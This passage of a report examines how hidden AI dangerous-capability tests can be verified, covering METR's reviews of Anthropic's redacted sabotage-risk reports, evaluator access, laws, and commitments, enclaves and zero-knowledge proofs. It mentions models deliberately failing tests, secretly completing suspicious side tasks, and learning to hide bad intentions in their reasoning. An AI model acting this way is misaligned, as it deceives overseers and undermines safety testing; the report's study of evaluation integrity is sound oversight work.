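The other three models score about the same on both suites, so difficulty doesn't explain why the developer's model scores 18 points lower on the developer's suite. The developer may have trained it to fail those questions, or safety training on similar questions may have made it refuse them.

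Someone who reads both suites could compare the items on which the model did unexpectedly badly. The UK institute and CAISI already test some models together, as they did with Kimi K3, so each could review the other's private items and publish an attestation. The next section covers double-blind tests, which could let both sides keep their material private.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

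METR has reviewed two unredacted Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. The reviews are useful examples of an outsider commenting on text that the public can't read, although the reports concern a model's behavior and Anthropic's safeguards more than test questions.

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It also shared a draft review by one of its internal teams. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and returned its criticisms on February 25. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

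The public version of the report has five redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five cuts as intellectual property and the fifth as public safety. METR accepted the intellectual property label overall, although one of those four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. For the fifth cut, METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It concluded that none of the five passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

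METR's comments on the labels are more informative than a general assurance that the redactions were reasonable. They suggest that METR checked each passage against the stated reason, and they reveal nothing secret.

METR also learned things that weren't in the report. Anthropic told it that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR published its reaction, which was to be slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed problems.

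However, METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information. Readers can see where a report has been redacted but not where something was omitted, so a company could get a perfect review of its redactions by never writing down the awkward facts. This limitation is serious for test suites because a report usually omits the hidden items instead of blacking them out. The nonpublic evidence that METR lists for this review doesn't include test items or answer keys.

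Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, but didn't use it. METR hopes to avoid such terms in future. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and disclosed the change. Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way. This is a simple protection against a veto, since readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

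The 2025 review, covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, shows the value of follow-up questions. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

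METR couldn't verify everything Anthropic told it. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models, including estimates of the computing power behind them, and METR couldn't directly check those estimates. It also planned to compare Anthropic's written answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

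A reviewer can also agree with a report's conclusion without thinking the report supports it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, even though it found Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research weak. It relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Readers who knew only that METR agreed would have overestimated its confidence in Anthropic's evidence.

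Near the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states in one sentence that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no further redacted information from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI was important to its conclusions. Any attestation could begin with a similar sentence.

### When an attestation deserves belief

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator can work inside a company and still learn little if it has too little time or the wrong files.

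The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about those conditions and about their conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* draws on one such disclosure by SecureBio. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four.

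Other evaluators have had experiences like SecureBio's. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organization, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If a biologist needs 20 minutes to check each item in the hypothetical suite properly, four eight-hour days would be enough for 96 of the 200 items, with no time left for the transcripts. Checking the 140 items in the model attestation would take nearly six days.

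The lack of time before a release is an easier problem to solve for a reviewer than for an evaluator. The suite usually exists before the model does, so its owner can have the items checked months in advance. The reviewer then has to read only the model's answers and the scores just before release.

Access is harder to describe than time because it comes in several kinds. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

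| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | See all of its internal workings and fine-tune it | Comprehensive |

They argue that deeper access to a model reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. But an evaluator could fine-tune the model freely without having read any of the developer's test items, so an attestation should describe access to the model and access to the items separately.

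An evaluator's independence depends partly on its financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also wants them to have no financial or operational dependence on it. That is a sensible standard, but Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, also has a business relationship with Anthropic, whose tools it promotes to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

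METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that such connections are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise have usually met. Disclosing these conflicts is therefore more realistic than banning them, except where a conflict concerns the items under review.

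SecureBio may have such a conflict. According to *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organization, it helped develop several of the biology tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If that chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work, and another organization should check those items.

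The company usually chooses the reviewer as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. A fixed fee paid in advance removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but the reviewer may still hope for more work. It would be better if a regulator or other outside body picked the reviewer from a list of qualified people.

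An attestation is also less credible if the company can suppress it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, a company could call the number of faulty items confidential and keep it out of the report, even though readers need that number most.

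### What the law requires

NPR reported that no law requires outside evaluations of AI models. The main American laws deal with documents companies publish and contain little about the tests behind them.

California's SB 53 allows developers of the most advanced models to redact the safety documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other reasons. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

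But SB 53 requires only summaries of those assessments and their results. A developer can leave the test items out of the document and so has no redactions to justify. The duty to retain unredacted information doesn't clearly apply to the items either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which comes close to requiring them to preserve the test items. New York later rewrote the act largely on California's model, with a similar approach to redactions.

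Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits from 2028, so NPR's statement may soon be out of date. But an auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety procedures without reading any test items, so the audits will help with hidden tests only if auditors ask to see the tests.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to using independent external evaluators. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to an existing one, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

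To prevent gaming, the Code also prohibits a company from training its models on outside evaluators' questions or the answers without permission when those evaluators test a model already on the market. This protects an evaluator's private suite on paper, but the evaluator would have trouble detecting a breach. The rule doesn't give outsiders access to the developer's own suite, which the developer can keep private apart from the random samples that go to the AI Office.

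### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

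The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

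By October 15, Anthropic had agreed to better terms with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions. Clubic reports that, to limit leaks, the team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

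Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

METR could presumably read Anthropic's test items. Its team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, the architecture of Anthropic's models, but test items aren't among these exclusions. However, the reviews METR published in October and November of Anthropic's August risk report concern misalignment and automated research, which are not the areas with the most hazardous test questions.

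SecureBio is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter on weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the third and SecureBio in the first, which is the most restricted. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is the organization best placed to spot a wrong answer in a hidden biology test, but it would need that approval to publish the error. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

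OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The evaluators can receive training and evaluation data where their work requires it, which could include test items. But the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not on biological or chemical weapons.

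Apollo's terms with OpenAI are fairly good on redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter about conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

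Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. One such claim could be that nobody trained the model on the hidden test items or taught it to fail them. A reviewer with only the test suite has to take the developer's word for this, but an embedded evaluator could search the training data and read the records of how the model changed during training.

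Neither the reported terms of these agreements nor NPR's account of the White House accord includes a specific promise of access to withheld test items. A company could fix this by adding a sentence to its contracts that lets the evaluator read every item, answer key and transcript behind a published score. For the most hazardous biology items, it might have to limit this right to a few screened specialists in a reading room, but those specialists should be as free to publish their conclusions as METR is now.

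## Using cryptography and secure hardware to verify hidden tests

A specialist in a reading room can check every item and answer key in a suite, but usually has to trust that the model answered those same items. The suite's owner could correct the worst questions before the visit, or replace some items after seeing the score. Cryptography can make such changes detectable. Secure hardware can also let an evaluator test a company's model without showing the company the questions.

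### Committing to the items in advance

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing "75 °C" to "74 °C" in the baking item gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

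The hypothetical evaluator could use this to commit to its 200 items:

1. Put each item in its own file, with its answer key, scoring rule, topic and a label that says whether it is hazardous.
2. Generate a long random value for each file and keep it secret.
3. Hash each file together with its random value, and publish the 200 fingerprints before testing any model.
4. To open an item later, give an inspector the file and the random value. The inspector hashes them and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

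The published fingerprint is c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function, r is the random value, m is the file and ‖ joins r and m end to end. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) requires a commitment to be hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that the owner can't later produce a different file that matches it.

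The random value keeps the file hidden. Suppose a developer has logged a multiple-choice question with four options. If the evaluator had hashed the file alone, the developer could find the answer by hashing the question with each option and seeing which hash matched. Including a random value the developer doesn't know prevents this.

Each item has its own fingerprint, so the evaluator can reveal one without revealing the others. Including the hazard label in the fingerprint stops the evaluator from deciding later that an embarrassing item is too dangerous to show.

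The owner should publish only one list of fingerprints, in a place where it can't backdate them. Otherwise it could commit to ten versions of the suite and later point to the most flattering one.

### Opening items at random

Suppose a model solves 130 of the 200 items, or 65%, and the owner wants its score below the 60% threshold. The owner replaces 20 items the model solved with 20 it fails, which lowers the score to 110, or 55%.

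An inspector cleared to read hazardous items then opens 20 at random and checks each file against its fingerprint and against the transcript of the model's answer. A swapped item can't pass both checks, because the replacement doesn't match the fingerprint and the original doesn't match the transcript. But by the same sampling formula as before, there is about an 11% chance that the 20 items include no swapped ones.

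Replacing just 11 items would be enough to bring the score down to 119, or 59.5%, and would be harder to catch:

| Items opened | Chance of missing all 20 swaps | Chance of missing all 11 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 30% |
| 27 | 5% | 19% |
| 47 | 0.3% | 5% |

If the owner can't or won't open a chosen item, the inspector should count it as swapped. Otherwise, the owner could hide a swap by refusing to open that item.

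The owner must not choose which items to open, because it would open 20 of the 180 that it had not altered. It also must not learn the choice too early. If it knew the 20 numbers before it committed, it could put good items in those places and anything in the rest. If it learned them between the commitment and the test, it could swap out the items that nobody was going to open and avoid detection. The draw should therefore come after the owner has published the fingerprints, run the test and committed to the transcripts in the same way.

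An auditor who chooses which test items to inspect knows that the owner didn't choose them, but outsiders can't check this. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out this weakness in TRUCE, an earlier scheme for private test data in which the auditor picks which committed items to open. A friendly auditor could pick items that the owner had suggested.

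Election auditors fix a list of the ballots first, and then draw a sample using a random number generated in public, for example with dice. The evaluator could similarly announce that it will use the national lottery numbers from a particular future date. Anyone could then hash those numbers together with 1, 2, 3 and so on, divide each result by 200 and use the remainder to pick an item, skipping repeats. Everybody would pick the same 20 items without seeing any of them.

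An owner that kept the original items could still defeat the inspection by forging transcripts with plausible answers. The inspector could compare the transcripts with the developer's logs, but this doesn't help if the owner is the developer.

### Commitments in proposals for AI testing

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes PeerBench, a platform that would publish hashes of its tests and show reviewers small random portions while the tests were in use. Reviewers would check those portions against the hashes and rerun the scoring. After retiring a test, the platform would publish all of it, along with the models' responses, so anyone could look for faults.

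This would work well for the evaluator's 80 publishable items, but not for the 120 hazardous ones, which the evaluator can never publish. PeerBench would also show reviewers the items in a form meant to prevent copying, such as images. A reviewer could still photograph the screen, so a reading room is safer for hazardous material.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. This would reliably date the commitments, as would printing them in a newspaper. The paper also proposes keeping graders blind, because language models acting as judges in its pilot study changed some of their scores once they were no longer blind.

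A developer can also commit to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses the example of an insurance company whose model has passed an audit. A commitment to the model lets customers check that the company hasn't switched to a different one, while the model stays private.

Here too, the developer should commit to its model before receiving the questions, if it receives them at all. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a workflow in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to its model. In a dangerous-capability test, that order would let a developer train its model to fail the questions and then commit to the altered version.

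### Hashmarks

With an ordinary commitment, outsiders have to wait for the owner to open an item. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a test that anyone could grade without the answer key. The questions are public, but the answers appear only as hashes. To grade a model's answer, a tester hashes it the same way and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

Experts would build the test like this:

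1. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers, using the question in place of a secret random value.
2. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they feel confident about and hash their answers too.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.

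The auditor can see from the matching hashes that several experts gave the same answer, without learning what it is. This protects against wrong answer keys better than a plain commitment does, although experts can make the same mistake.

The main weakness is that an attacker can guess answers. A tester has to be able to hash an answer, so an attacker can hash thousands of candidates and look for a match. Bricman's remedy is a deliberately slow hash function. With his suggested settings, one core of an ordinary computer processor computes about one hash a minute. Each hash also includes the question, so an attacker has to start again for every item.

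At that speed, a yes-or-no question takes two minutes to crack. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemical names, trying them all takes about a week on one core, or less than two hours on 100 cores. A language model can shorten the search by suggesting the most likely names first. Bricman replies that the aim is to make guessing require a lot of computation, not to make it impossible, and that a model whose guesses include the answer already has some of the knowledge.

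The answer must also match exactly, because changing one character changes the whole hash. The baking item accepts any water temperature from 30 to 45 °C and requires an explanation in words, so it would have to become much narrower. If the evaluator asked only for the best temperature as a whole number, an attacker could try every value from 0 to 100 in under two hours. Hashmarks suit answers that are short and unambiguous but hard to guess, such as an obscure chemical's standard name, and few laboratory-troubleshooting questions have answers like that.

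For dangerous capabilities, publishing the questions may be an even bigger problem. Someone who writes sensitive evaluations objected in an online discussion that the questions contain too much dangerous information, even without answers. Mixing them with harmless decoys would help, but some would still be unsafe to ask.

In the hypothetical suite, 70 of the 120 hazardous items have questions that point to a promising step, and another ten are hazardous in combination. Hashmarks could work for at most the remaining 40, whose danger lies in the answer, and only if those answers were short and exact. Even then, anyone might be able to get the answers by pasting the questions into a capable model. A developer that wanted a low score could also train its model to fail the published questions, and Bricman acknowledges that the protocol can't ensure honest answers.

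### Mutual privacy and secure enclaves

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret from the public may still have to send them to the company that runs the model. The company could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but those are usually among its most valuable secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M, and it is mutual if both pairs overlap. Both pairs overlap in an ordinary test, because the evaluator needs to run the model that the owner wants to hide, and the owner needs the questions that the evaluator wants to hide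 to feed into the model.

A secure enclave gives both sides a place to run the test without handing anything to each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that others can recognize the chip's signature.
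2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.
3. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes. This signed report is a remote attestation.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they have agreed to run. They also check that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
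5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the items, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

A remote attestation is a signed report, produced by a machine, that uses hashes to identify the software it is running. It differs from an expert's attestation, which is about the quality of a test. The hashes are of little use unless both parties know what the software does. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the software to get exactly the same hashes. The signed report would still be valid if the agreed software had a flaw that leaked data.

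Both sides may also have code they want to hide. Under the scheme that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, either side can redact parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data outside.

An enclave could also guard against forged transcripts. The agreed program could hash each item as it loads, compare the hashes with the evaluator's published fingerprints, and sign the transcripts before anyone could alter them.

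### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data its owners don't want to share, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

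The participants wrote the test program using fake versions of the model and the data. Both organizations reviewed and approved the program before it ran on an NVIDIA H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent most of the time agreeing on what to run.

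Since the trial protected no real secrets, it couldn't show whether a company would trust the system with a valuable model. It also left the model's architecture fully visible to the researcher, which a company would be unlikely to accept for a new model. A larger test might also leak information through the timing of messages between processors, which remained an open problem.

### The 2026 double-blind evaluations

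Google DeepMind took the next step with a private model. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's smaller models, on prompts that Google wasn't meant to see. Two outside organizations ran them:

| | MLCommons prompts | Singapore prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
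| Source | AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before | The institute's own private set |
| Subject | Hazards including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime | Getting the model to produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context |

The tests ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with one H100 processor and Intel hardware that encrypted its memory. OpenMined's PySyft software handled code submission and approval. AVERI encrypted the MLCommons prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

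Neither prompt set tested dangerous capabilities in the sense used here. Some of the MLCommons prompts concerned biological and chemical weapons, but AILuminate measures a model's behavior, not its capability.

The technical report on the tests doesn't give scores or the number of prompts. It shows that two organizations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave and that the test ran. This is an advance on the 2024 trial, but readers learn nothing about how safe the model is.

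### What AVERI still had to trust

In the 2026 tests, the prompts were supposed to be hidden from Google, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation report. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data and neither has much reason to. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should ask for a cloud provider and a verification service that don't belong to the developer.

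AVERI also couldn't inspect all of the code. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's private code ran in the enclave without passing the check for approved functions. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. In principle, such code could contain a way to copy the prompts. The hashes could show that nobody had changed the code, but not that it was harmless.

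The operating system had a smaller gap. Its source code was public and outsiders had validated its build process, but no outsider could build an identical copy because the process uses Google's private signing keys.

Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose all three weaknesses, and nothing suggests that Google exploited them. Google would also gain little by stealing a few prompts from a public demonstration. But a developer that might have to add costly safeguards because of a bioweapons test would have a stronger motive, so an evaluator shouldn't accept the same weaknesses in that test.

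Enclave hardware can also have flaws. Researchers have broken earlier generations by measuring side effects of the computation or by deliberately causing faults in the chip. A single successful attack on the 120 hazardous items could do lasting damage, unlike a leak of prompts that an evaluator can replace. The evaluator might start with its 40 harmless held-out items and move to the hazardous ones only after outside experts had tried and failed to break into the system.

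### What an enclave test costs

Encryption slows an ordinary test modestly. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. Encryption made ordinary use about 7% slower. When the testers also recorded the model's internal workings, the run took about 33% longer with encryption than without it.

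The figures differ because encryption mainly slows the link between the main processor and the graphics processors. The recording tool made the computer send instructions one at a time, which used that link much more often. A better tool could avoid some of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for a company that sells enclave services, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but they also published the high one.

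If computing costs rise in proportion to time, an ordinary test that costs $10,000 outside an enclave would cost about $10,700 inside one. The recording adds much more to the cost. In one set of measurements that McCann-Sayles and Verma report, it made a run about 3.5 times as long even without encryption, and the enclave lengthens that by a further third. For an ordinary test, staff time may well cost more than the encryption. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle, and they don't give a price for either test.

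Larger models also need more hardware. Flash-Lite fit on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors for its weights alone, and the connections between them would also need protection. For hacking tests, the evaluator would also have to put the model's tools and a target network inside the protected system.

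In March 2026, the US government's CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on private ways to test AI models, including where national security requires secrecy (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The examples in the announcement, however, are about AI's effects on the workforce and productivity.

A neutral organization that holds both the model and the test is a simpler alternative. NIST launched a program of this kind in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that data owners can submit test sets, developers can submit models, and NIST runs the evaluations in a closed environment. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

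Having an outside organization run the test avoids most of the cryptography, but both sides have to trust its staff and security. For a bioweapons test, a government agency with cleared staff might be easier to trust than a new kind of chip. A developer might still refuse to send the agency its most valuable weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an AI test, the statement could be that a committed model scored 52% on a committed set of items under a committed scoring rule. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model or the items, and without trusting a chip manufacturer.

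The method suits a developer that runs its own hidden suite, because producing the proof normally requires both the model and the questions, and the developer has both. It is less suitable for an outside evaluator, who would have to show its questions to the developer or persuade the developer to hand over the weights. Either choice brings back the mutual privacy problem.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes zero-knowledge methods as requiring far more computation than committing to data and opening a random sample. The proof has to cover the model's arithmetic. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, which comes to 200 trillion for a 1,000-token answer and about 40 quadrillion for a suite of 200 such answers. If another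 language model grades the answers, the proof has to cover the grader's arithmetic too.

The proof also depends on the developer committing to the items before the audit. Otherwise, the developer could pick the items after seeing the results and still produce a valid proof. For now, an enclave is the more practical choice for large models, though it requires more trust.

### What each method proves

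| Method | What it proves | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment with random opening | The opened items are the ones that the owner fixed in advance | The inspector, and the transcripts that link those items to the model |
| Hashmark | The model's answer matches the one that the experts agreed on | The experts, and that the model tried |
| Enclave with remote attestation | The stated software ran on a genuine chip. If that software checks fingerprints, the model and items were also the committed ones | The chip manufacturer, the verification service and whoever reviewed the software |
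| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model got the stated score on the committed items | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |

Proving that the tested model was the committed one doesn't show that the public will use the same model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release, and suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about that version. A fingerprint could serve as this identifier.

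For dangerous capabilities, though, the two fingerprints should often differ, because evaluators want to test a version without the safeguards that the public version has. Someone with access to the training records would have to confirm that the developer made the released model from the tested one and added only the safeguards.

None of these methods proves that the answer keys are correct. In the earlier example, 40 wrong keys lowered a capable model's score to 56%, below the threshold. The evaluator could commit to all 200 items, run them in a flawless enclave and publish a zero-knowledge proof of the score. Every check would succeed, but the evaluator would still wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability.

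The same is true of coverage and elicitation. If the suite leaves out the step that stops most amateurs, a commitment locks in the omission. An enclave can show exactly which prompt, tools and computing budget the evaluator used, but not whether a better prompt would have raised the score by 20 points or whether the model failed on purpose.

Experts have to judge these things by reading the suite. Their attestation could list the fingerprints of the items they read, months before a new model is ready. If the enclave later confirmed that the model had answered items with the same fingerprints, readers would know that the experts had checked the test the model took.
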